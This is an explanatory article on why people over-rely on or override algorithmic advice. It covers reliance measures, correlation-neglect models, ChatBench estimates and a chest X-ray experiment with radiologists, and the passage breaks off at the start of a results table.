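# Why people follow wrong algorithms and override right ones

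## Relying too much, too little, or in the wrong cases

Organisations that use algorithms for consequential decisions often let a person make the final decision. A judge sees a score for a defendant's risk of re-arrest and then decides on bail. A doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and a loan officer sees a recommendation to lend or refuse. "Algorithm" here means any system that gives a prediction or recommendation, from a simple risk score to a language model, and an override is a final human decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. The usual argument for this arrangement is that algorithms make mistakes and the person may catch them, perhaps because she has information about the case that the algorithm lacks. When this works, the two together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity.

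Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. People reject some correct advice and accept some wrong advice. They follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe (selective adherence), and when an algorithm's evidence overlaps with their own, they treat it as independent confirmation (correlation neglect). To improve on an algorithm, a person also has to know which of its recommendations are wrong, and knowing its overall accuracy is not enough to identify them.

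For a yes/no decision a case can end in four ways, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, lay out roughly like this:

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | right decision | wrong decision: under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | wrong decision: over-reliance | right decision |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. One person can do both, so they are not opposite ends of a single scale. Some researchers, including Schoeffer and colleagues, use the same terms for accepting too much or too little advice in total, which causes a lot of confusion. Discernment is the ability to tell right advice from wrong case by case, which is separate from how much advice a person accepts overall.

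### When overriding pays

Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a person overrides 20 of its recommendations. If the person picks those 20 at random, about 16 will be right and 4 wrong, so accuracy falls to about 80 − 16 + 4 = 68%. If the person overrides exactly the 20 errors, accuracy rises to 100%. If all 20 overridden recommendations were right, it falls to 60%. The person accepts 80% of the advice in all three cases. A manager who saw staff accepting 80% of the output of an 80%-accurate tool might well conclude that they trusted it about the right amount, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they overrode its errors or its correct answers.

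In a yes/no decision each override either fixes an error or spoils a right answer, so

accuracy with the person = accuracy of the algorithm + errors fixed − right answers spoiled.

Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. This is harder to achieve with a better algorithm, because its errors are rarer. A person must find errors at more than two and a half times their base rate to improve on an 80%-accurate algorithm, and at more than ten times to improve on a 95%-accurate one, which is wrong in only one case in twenty. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the 95%-accurate algorithm is wrong in a particular case may have noticed something real, since that is six times the usual rate, but she should still accept the recommendation. The number of overrides also matters. The 95%-accurate algorithm makes 5 errors in 100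 cases, so a person who overrides it 10 times can at best match its accuracy, even if she catches all five.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from a language model, drawn from a pool in which the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. Just under a third of their overrides were of wrong advice, compared with the quarter expected if they had overridden at random, so they had a little ability to tell good advice from bad. But their final accuracy was about 64%, lower than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

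In the same data, accuracy rose without any real gain in discernment. Some participants saw only the overall recommendation. Others also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, but the second group accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. They overrode 22.6% of the right advice, against 32.2% in the first group, and 35.4% of the wrong advice, against 43.8%. The gap between those two rates, a rough gauge of discernment, was 11.6 points in the first group and 12.8 in the second.

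Costs are seldom equal, and this changes the bar. Say that a missed illness does nine times the harm of an unneeded test. One catch then pays for nine false alarms, and a doctor should override an all-clear whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10%. In the other direction, she should override a recommendation to test only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 90%. The general threshold is

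cost of a wrong override ÷ (cost of a wrong override + cost of a wrong acceptance),

which comes to one half when the costs are equal. Take the 20 random overrides that cut accuracy from 80 to 68, and suppose that all 20 were overrides of all-clears. The doctor has ordered 16 needless tests and made 4 catches, each worth nine tests. Accuracy fell and the patients are better off. No discernment went into this, though; the algorithm's cut-off was simply in the wrong place for those costs, and testing everyone it had cleared would have done more good still. A drop in accuracy is thus weak evidence of bad overriding unless one also knows what each kind of mistake costs.

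Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise, keeps willingness to override apart from skill at it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, apply it to the checking of AI output. Let H be the share of wrong advice that a person overrides (hits) and F the share of right advice that she overrides (false alarms). Her sensitivity is

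d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Overriding at random gives 0; catching 84% of errors while spoiling 16% of right answers gives about 2. The two groups of car buyers come out at roughly 0.3 and 0.4. The other quantity in the theory is the criterion, the strength of evidence at which a person acts. Against a 95%-accurate algorithm with equal costs, the evidence in a case should be more than 19 times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right before she overrides. If leaving an error in place costs nine times as much as spoiling a right answer, a factor of just over 2 is enough. In these terms a person can be too suspicious or too lenient for the stakes and still have a perfectly good eye, or have her criterion in the right place and no eye at all.

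### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two older lines of research each focused on one of the two errors, and for a long time they developed largely separately.

Work on automation bias began in aviation in the 1990s, as automated systems took over more of the monitoring in cockpits. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term for giving an automated system's output too much weight against other evidence, such as the readings on other instruments. A pilot commits an error of commission by following a wrong direction from the system, and an error of omission by failing to act on a problem because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are easy to overlook when over-reliance is described as accepting bad recommendations. The absence of an alarm amounts to a recommendation to carry on, and a person can rely on it too much without consciously accepting anything.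 Engineers and psychologists in this field also knew about under-reliance. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", though the accidents that worried them were mostly ones in which crews had trusted the machine.

Psychologists of judgment started with the problem of people relying too little on algorithms. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas did better than human experts. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Yet people kept preferring the experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this preference its name and proposed a cause.

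In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants played the part of admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students, which was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. All five of the researchers' studies found this pattern, including one in which participants chose between the model's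 forecasts and an anonymous stranger's instead of their own. They attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

Since the model outperformed the humans in all five studies, choosing the human was a mistake on average. The studies could not show whether people can tell when to rely on the model, because participants made one choice for all ten forecasts and could not use the model for only some of the students.

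Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person. They also noted that the earlier evidence was mixed. For instance, people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, but these are matters of taste, and it was unclear how far such results applied to estimates with a right answer. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe sets in after people see an algorithm err, and they allowed that people might trust one they had no experience of. People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgment to the algorithm's. Both papers are about how much people rely on algorithms, which can change without people getting better at spotting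 bad recommendations. Someone with no ability to spot them could still show appreciation at first and aversion after seeing a few errors.

### What the measures miss

The most common measures of reliance also don't show whether people relied on AI in the right cases. In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that did measure this and kept 22 of 729 results. They excluded several others because those studies recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or whether people switched answers.

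Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the algorithm's, including those the person would have made without its advice. If a person and an algorithm are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 68 of 100 yes/no cases even if the person never sees the advice. An agreement rate of 68% may therefore mean that the advice had no effect.

Researchers can measure switching to separate reliance on an algorithm from coincidental agreement. They ask for an answer before showing the algorithm's advice, keep only the cases where the two differ, and count how often the person changes to the algorithm's answer. This count doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

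For estimates on a scale, such as a price or a probability, there is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight is the only one of the usual measures that extends to numerical estimates, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and Logg and colleagues used it. It too ignores whether the advice was good. It is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and an average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the people adopted it fully and the other half ignored it.

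Sixteen of the 22 studies report the accuracy of the final decision, which does reflect whether people were right or wrong. But accuracy can also rise just because people accept more advice from an algorithm that is better than they are, as the car buyers showed. Trust ratings are an even worse measure of whether people rely on an algorithm in the right cases. Trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for relying on the system, since time pressure or self-confidence can determine whether people do so.

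Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance match the four outcomes most closely, but researchers divide by different totals, so comparing rates across papers requires checking the denominator. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases where people first disagreed with a wrong recommendation and defines over-reliance as the share in which they switched to it. Raees and Papangelis divide by all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues report outcomes as shares of all trials. For example, the car buyers with the plainest display accepted wrong advice in 14% of all trials, which is 56% of the trials in which the advice was wrong.

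A newer pair of measures, in use since 2023, covers only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept her answer. Together they come close to measuring discernment, and about half of the 22 studies report them. Both measures require a first answer. All but two of the studies ran at least one procedure in which people decided before seeing the advice, but many real decisions have no such step, as Schoeffer and colleagues note. A person who has already given an answer may also anchor on it. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, mostly crowd workers.

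*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how much people rely on an algorithm from which cases they rely on it in. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the algorithm when her own answer differs from it. It then considers an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the algorithm each are to be right in each case, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. If this decision-maker must accept advice exactly as often as the real participants did, but can still choose the best cases in which to accept it, the drop in her score measures the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining gap between her constrained score and the participants' actual score is the loss from relying in the wrong cases.

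The method shows that discernment could have added little in an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The algorithm was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on following it every time. Discernment mattered more in an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The participants did accept advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. They fell short of the ideal mainly because they accepted advice on the wrong questions, so getting them to accept less advice across the board would have made almost no difference.

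The main estimate of the ideal score exaggerates that shortfall. It treats the recorded outcomes as if the decision-maker could have known them, which makes the ideal score too high. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser estimate that guards against this and reached the same conclusions.

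## Models of how people combine advice with their own information

On average, extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, because she can ignore worthless advice and give useful advice the weight it deserves. Some of her decisions will still turn out worse, because good advice is sometimes wrong. But if people make worse decisions on average with an algorithm's advice than without it, and reading the advice didn't take time or attention they needed elsewhere, they are combining it incorrectly with what they already know, even if the algorithm is poor.

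Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write the effect of advice as a difference:

gain from advice = what a perfect user would gain − what the person loses by using the advice imperfectly.

The equation is exact for squared error and some other standard ways of scoring a prediction. A perfect user's gain is never negative, but it depends on what she already knew, so the algorithm's accuracy is a poor guide to it. An algorithm that finds the same features in an X-ray as an expert radiologist could help a novice a lot and the expert hardly at all. If its benchmark score rises because it gets better at things its users already know, they gain little from the improvement.

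### Counting the same evidence twice

Odds are easier to combine than probabilities. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + strength of the person's evidence + strength of the algorithm's evidence,

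where strength means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This sum is right only if the person and the algorithm make their errors for unrelated reasons. They may still agree most of the time, simply because both are usually right.

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm assess the same image, each starting from even odds, and each arrives at an 80% chance of disease. If they used unrelated signs, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same shadow, the algorithm's estimate adds nothing new and the answer is still 80%. If they share half their evidence, the answer is about 86%, at least when the evidence follows a normal distribution. The doctor sees the same two numbers in all three cases, so she needs to know something about where the algorithm's 80% came from to work out the right answer. If she always concludes 94%, she shows correlation neglect.

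The mistake can be much larger when the condition is rare. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that one person in 1,000 has, and a doctor and an algorithm who each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm multiplies the odds of disease by 70, which still leaves only a 6.5% chance that the patient has it. Two independent alarms raise the chance to 83.1%, so two sources can be decisive together even when each is nearly useless alone. But if the same shadow caused both alarms, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the second alarm as confirmation may treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

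People double-count evidence even when they know exactly how it overlaps. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a number, such as how many items an imaginary container held, using noisy estimates from four computers. One group of 47 saw all four estimates. Another group of 47 saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one from another computer. The second group could work out the four original estimates and average them. Simply averaging the messages they saw would give the first computer's estimate five-eighths of the weight instead of the correct quarter. In one round, the true number was 10,000, the correct calculation gave about 7,232, and the simple average gave about 4,888.

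Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale from 0 (the correct calculation) to 1 (the plain average). The median was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for people who saw the four estimates directly. Tripling the payments made almost no difference, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. In a statistical model with two types of people, about 17% were nearly correct and the other 83% made little correction for the overlap.

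Enke and Zimmermann report that most participants had the skills to do the calculation, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Drawing participants' attention to the underlying estimates had a large effect on their answers, and the median error disappeared in a simpler version of the task. These results suggest that the mistake can be corrected, but the participants knew exactly which information the messages shared, whereas users of algorithms seldom know what information their sources have in common.

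Wishful thinking can make people worse at recognizing when signals share a source. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, gave people signals about their own performance on an IQ test and asked how likely it was that the signals came from the same source. Participants generally underestimated how much identical signals raise that likelihood, especially when the news was good. People may therefore be least inclined to discount agreement between signals when the signals are favorable.

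### When distrust protects and when it costs

Someone who double-counts an algorithm's evidence can limit the damage by not trusting the algorithm much. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this helps. The same six researchers wrote the Bayesian framework, but this model concerns a yes/no question with even starting odds. The evidence consists of many separate cues, of which the person has some and the algorithm has some. Five quantities determine how well they do together:

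- τH and τA are the capabilities of the person and the algorithm, meaning how much information their cues contain. Either one alone has an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the algorithm's cues that the person already has.
- α is her awareness of the overlap, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she judges it correctly).
- β is her trust, a factor by which she multiplies the algorithm's evidence. At 1 she gives it full weight and at 0.25 a quarter.

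She adds up the two sets of evidence with weights

wH = (τH − αλτA) ÷ (τH − α²λ²τA) for her own, and

wA = βτH(1 − αλ) ÷ (τH − α²λ²τA) for the algorithm's,

and answers yes if the total is positive. Her accuracy is then

Φ[(wHτH + wAτA) ÷ √(2(wH²τH + wA²τA + 2wHwAλτA))].

The numerator measures how far the combined evidence points towards the truth on average, and the denominator measures its noise. The last term under the root is the extra noise from counting shared errors twice. If she ignores the overlap altogether, α is 0 and the weights become 1 and β.

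In this model, low trust (a low β) means treating the algorithm's stated confidence as exaggerated. It doesn't necessarily imply a low opinion of the algorithm's ability. A weak forecaster whose probabilities are well calibrated will often say 55% and rarely say 95%, but her 95% deserves as much weight as anyone else's.

Take a person with τH = 1, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an algorithm with τA = 0.5, which is right 69.1% of the time. She ignores any overlap. Together they score:

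| | No overlap (λ = 0) | Full overlap (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust (β = 1)** | 80.7% | 74.9% |
| **Quarter trust (β = 0.25)** | 78.3% | 75.9% |

With no overlap, she loses 2.4 points by distrusting the algorithm. With full overlap, the algorithm has no cues that she lacks, and she gains a point by distrusting it. Without distrust, she would lose that point because she would count the half of her cues that the algorithm also has twice and the other half once, although all of them deserve equal weight. If the algorithm had all of her cues, she would count every cue twice, which would leave her answers unchanged and make only her confidence wrong.

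Three outcomes are possible. In complementarity, the pair does better than either alone. In impairment, the person does best alone, and in automation the algorithm does. For someone who ignores overlap, the pair beats the person alone only if

τA > τH(β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β.

A second, longer formula gives the capability above which the algorithm alone beats the pair. Converting both thresholds into the algorithm's own accuracy makes them easier to read. For the same person, 76.0% accurate alone, with full trust:

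| Overlap | Person does best alone | Pair does best | Algorithm does best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | always | never |
| 0.5 | never | below 81.6% | above 81.6% |
| 0.9 | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% |

At an overlap of 0.9, the algorithm has to be almost exactly as good as she is for the two to gain from working together. Cutting her trust to a quarter makes weak algorithms much safer to use, and at the same overlap, one that is 62.4% accurate is good enough to help. But distrust also makes her less useful alongside strong algorithms. With no overlap, the pair always beats the algorithm if she trusts it fully, but at quarter trust the algorithm does better alone once its accuracy passes 84.1%.

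A more capable algorithm can also make her less accurate when λ is above 1 − β/2, which is 0.5 at full trust and 0.875 at quarter trust. For example, if the overlap is 0.9 and she trusts the algorithm fully, the pair's accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1% as the algorithm improves from useless (50% accuracy) to about 65%. The better algorithm supplies more evidence, but she already has nine-tenths of it, and counting that part twice does more harm than the new part does good. Further improvement adds enough new evidence to reverse the fall, and the pair regains her solo accuracy when the algorithm reaches 73.6%.

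These losses are small. At full trust, double-counting leaves a yes/no decision-maker at most about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than she would be alone, whatever her ability, the algorithm's ability or the overlap. In the model, people who overtrust the algorithm can lose more, and the pair can fall much further below a strong algorithm's accuracy than below the person's. Suppose an algorithm has all the evidence of our 76.0% person and three times as much besides, so that it is right 92.1% of the time. With its advice, she is right 90.9% of the time at full trust and 85.7% at quarter trust. Because the algorithm already has all her evidence, adding her judgment can only lower accuracy, and most of the loss at quarter trust comes from her distrust.

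Kong and colleagues use the model to recommend withholding a weak algorithm, providing a middling one and letting a strong one decide alone. They also suggest training algorithms on what people miss, because lower overlap with the person's information helps the pair even if the algorithm is no more accurate. Making an algorithm more capable doesn't by itself reduce overlap. If it gains cues at random from the same pool of information, the share of its cues that the person already has stays about the same. A new kind of data, such as a sensor reading the person can't see, would change that share.

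Amin and colleagues also conclude that automation is inevitable for people who neglect overlap, because with any overlap, a capable enough algorithm does better alone. This assumes that the algorithm keeps improving while people keep using it in the same way. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include learning over repeated use.

### When confidence matters

Double-counting does more harm when someone has to estimate a quantity, as in the earlier model by Amin and colleagues. In that model, a person guesses a number and her loss is the squared error. She starts with some general knowledge of which numbers are likely, and if she is too confident in her evidence, she strays too far from that knowledge. Suppose she and the algorithm have identical evidence, and it is as informative as her general knowledge. Her expected squared error is 0.50 when she works alone and 0.56 when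 she treats the algorithm's copy as independent. In a yes/no decision with even starting odds, the same mistake would not have made her less accurate.

Amin and colleagues find that, with squared error and full trust, any algorithm helps the decision-maker, however weak it is, if less than half of its information overlaps with hers. If more than half overlaps, a weak algorithm hurts and a stronger one may help. If her evidence and her general knowledge are equally informative and the overlap is above three-quarters, combining her judgment with the algorithm's is never the best choice. She should decide alone until the algorithm is better than she is, and then the algorithm should decide alone.

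Uneven starting odds bring the yes/no model closer to this result. Kong and colleagues show that if the pair does worse than the person or the algorithm alone at even odds, it can't do better at any other odds. The range in which the pair does best also shrinks as the starting odds become more uneven. Doctors looking for rare diseases and officials looking for rare frauds work at very uneven odds, so the small losses in the even-odds example probably understate how much double-counting can harm their decisions.

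### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a dataset released in 2025 in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates come from 2,199 answers by 315 of these workers, who first answered alone, stated their confidence, and then chatted with a language model that recommended a definite answer.

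AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, from 61.2% to 82.4%. But workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. They corrected 51 of its errors and rejected 89 of its right answers, which accounts for the 3.3-point shortfall. Workers using Llama corrected 74 errors and rejected 66 right answers. They scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the theoretical model, GPT-4o falls in the automation region and Llama on the border between automation and complementarity.

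Workers responded to the two models in much the same way. They gained more from one mostly because it was right more often when they were wrong.

The estimate of β is 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. They still took GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time when they disagreed with it, because the measured evidence from the AI was often so strong that even a quarter of it outweighed the judgment of a worker who said she was very confident.

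Kong and colleagues measured that evidence by each model's accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at the same question. For about 62% of the observations, the model was right every time or wrong every time, so they capped its log-odds to keep them finite. Depending on the cap, β ranges from 0.22 to 0.37, which is still far below 1. But the workers saw only one conversation and did not know how the other attempts had gone. A sensible person without that information would also give the AI less than full weight, so some of the apparent distrust may be ignorance of how reliable the model was on that question.

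To estimate the possible benefit of better trust, the researchers simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. The rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, it picked the AI's answer about 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below the 88.4% that workers would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer.

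With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which was not possible with the rule. If so, the workers had some ability to tell good advice from bad that was lost under the rule, and telling them to trust Llama more in general could have hurt their performance.

The evidence on double-counting is much less conclusive. One method estimates the workers' awareness of overlap at 0.315 and another at 1, which would mean they didn't neglect it at all. Both methods reject complete neglect. The methods also give different estimates of the overlap itself. One gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, while the other gives 0.07 and 0.13, reversing the order. Kong and colleagues prefer the second pair because it comes directly from how human and AI performance vary together across questions.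 On that measure, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning.

Even the highest of these figures, a β of 0.285, is too low to test the model's most surprising prediction, that counting shared evidence twice can make people do worse with AI than alone. At that β, weak AI can hurt a double-counting worker only if overlap exceeds about 0.86. ChatBench is therefore good evidence that people gave a strong AI model too little weight, but it provides almost no test of this prediction.

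Both AI models date from 2024, and current ones are far more accurate on questions like these. If workers still used advice the same way, the newer models would be further into the automation region, and workers would lose more than 2.6 points by underweighting them.

### Wrong weights and wrong cases

These models assume that a person knows how strong the algorithm's evidence is in every case and applies the same rule each time, so she can go wrong only by giving evidence the wrong weight. Real users often see only a recommendation, or a confidence figure they can't check. The models therefore don't capture whether people can tell a strong recommendation from a weak one, which is a large part of discernment.

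The assumption of a fixed weight is also doubtful. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. They would therefore overreact to hesitant advice and underreact to confident advice, so no single β would describe them. Most of the AI evidence in ChatBench was at its maximum strength, so the estimate of 0.285 may mainly reflect how people respond to strong evidence, and they might give hesitant advice more weight.

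Guo and colleagues, who compare people with an ideal decision-maker, need no assumptions about weights or normal distributions. They express both kinds of loss as shares of the most that working together could add, which is the distance from the baseline (the better of the person's and the algorithm's scores alone) to the ideal score:

loss from relying the wrong amount = (ideal − ideal at the actual acceptance rate) ÷ (ideal − baseline)

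loss from relying in the wrong cases = (ideal at the actual acceptance rate − actual) ÷ (ideal − baseline).

Suppose the baseline is 80%, the ideal 90%, the ideal at the actual acceptance rate 88%, and the actual score 81%. The person and the algorithm together score higher than either would alone, but they achieve only a tenth of the possible gain. They miss a fifth of it because the person accepts the algorithm's advice too often or too rarely, and the other seven-tenths because the person accepts it in the wrong cases.

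The two losses can change in opposite directions, and an average accuracy score can hide both changes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first lost less from relying on the algorithm the wrong amount and slightly more from relying on it in the wrong cases.

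Kong and colleagues link the loss from relying the wrong amount to their trust parameter, and the loss from relying in the wrong cases to their parameter for awareness of overlap. The match is loose because a person can choose the wrong cases for many reasons unrelated to overlap, such as misreading the algorithm's explanation or misjudging her own ability. Guo and colleagues' method counts all such failures but can't separate them. It also doesn't cover people who settle on a number between their own answer and the algorithm's, since it only allows choosing one or the other.

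ChatBench fits the yes/no model imperfectly in other ways. The questions had four options, and workers got 61% right alone, so the odds were not even. The accuracy formula gives 84% from GPT-4o's estimated capability, but GPT-4o scored 88.4%. Kong and colleagues therefore report observed accuracies throughout and use the model only to interpret them.

The models show that double-counting and distrust can each produce the losses seen in experiments, and how the two interact. Measuring how often people double-count in real work requires the person's judgment alone, the algorithm's judgment, the person's judgment with advice, and the truth, all for the same kind of case, preferably in a field where the person's and the algorithm's information overlap heavily. Researchers who recorded all four in an experiment with professional radiologists estimated that the radiologists both gave the AI too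 little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own.

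## The radiology experiment: underweighting and double-counting

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. Their paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first appeared in 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026.

The radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the image, so the history was contextual information, which is relevant information that the person has and the algorithm lacks. For example, a shadow on the lung probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer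 becomes more likely without a cough.

The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding on a list. Before starting, the radiologists read how the AI's accuracy compared with other radiologists', looked at its output for 50 example X-rays, and had to correctly answer questions about it, including whether it used the clinical history. For each finding, they then set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity, which is a cloudy area in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

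Comparing a radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI would show how she uses it, but she may remember the patient. The researchers therefore used three designs. In the first, each of 159 radiologists assessed 60 patients once, 15 under each of four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two-week breaks seem to have kept memory from influencing later assessments, because the VinMec radiologists' assessments moved towards AI predictions they could see but not towards ones they had seen in an earlier session.

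The researchers also needed a right answer for each case. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mostly for patients they already suspect of being ill. So five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, read every case along with the patient's history. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with these specialists, counting a finding as present if the average of the five probability estimates was above 50%.

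### No average gain from the AI

By that standard, the AI had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the finding is given a higher probability of having it than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and the best combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgments scored 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

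When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their reports moved 18.3% closer to those predictions, and they took about 4% longer. But their reports came no closer to the specialists' verdicts. With the X-ray alone, the distance between a report and the verdict (1 if the finding was present, 0 if not) averaged 0.226. Seeing the AI's predictions raised this distance by 0.003, which is well within the margin of error, while seeing the clinical history cut it by 0.009, or 4.0%. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference to these results.

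The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Reports improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent. When its prediction was uncertain, reports got worse and radiologists made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Someone who used the predictions perfectly would not, on average, do worse by seeing the uncertain ones.

The distance measure makes this harm look somewhat clearer than it is, because an accurate probability can score worse than an overconfident one. If the true chance of a finding is 30%, a radiologist who reports 30% will be 0.42 away from the verdict on average, while one who reports 5% will be only 0.32 away. Counting wrong decisions can also overstate the harm. The median radiologist acted as if missing a finding was twice as bad as a false alarm, so some of the extra follow-ups that turned out to be unnecessary may have been worth recommending.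 But when Agarwal and colleagues simulated a perfect user of the same information, her score on the same distance measure improved with the AI, so flaws in the scoring are unlikely to explain the whole loss.

### The estimated rule

Agarwal and colleagues describe what the radiologists did with a version of Bayes' rule that has two adjustable weights:

final log-odds = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds of the radiologist's own judgment.

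A perfect user has b = 1 and d = 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own judgment, which the researchers call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she shows automation bias.

She can also misjudge the strength of the AI's evidence before weighting it. She should count only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. If she double-counts, she gives the prediction the strength it would have if she knew nothing about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, a general form of correlation neglect that doesn't require normally distributed evidence.

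To estimate the weights, they used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. A radiologist's report without the AI gave her own judgment. The strength of a prediction taken by itself came from comparing the odds it implied with the odds for patients in general. To find what the prediction added to her knowledge, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from her reports and the AI's predictions together, then subtracted her own log-odds from the model's. Any single report contains some chance error, so they used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to filter it out. Finally, they looked for the b and d that best reproduced her reports with the AI, once for each way of judging its strength:

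| How the radiologist judges the AI's evidence | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
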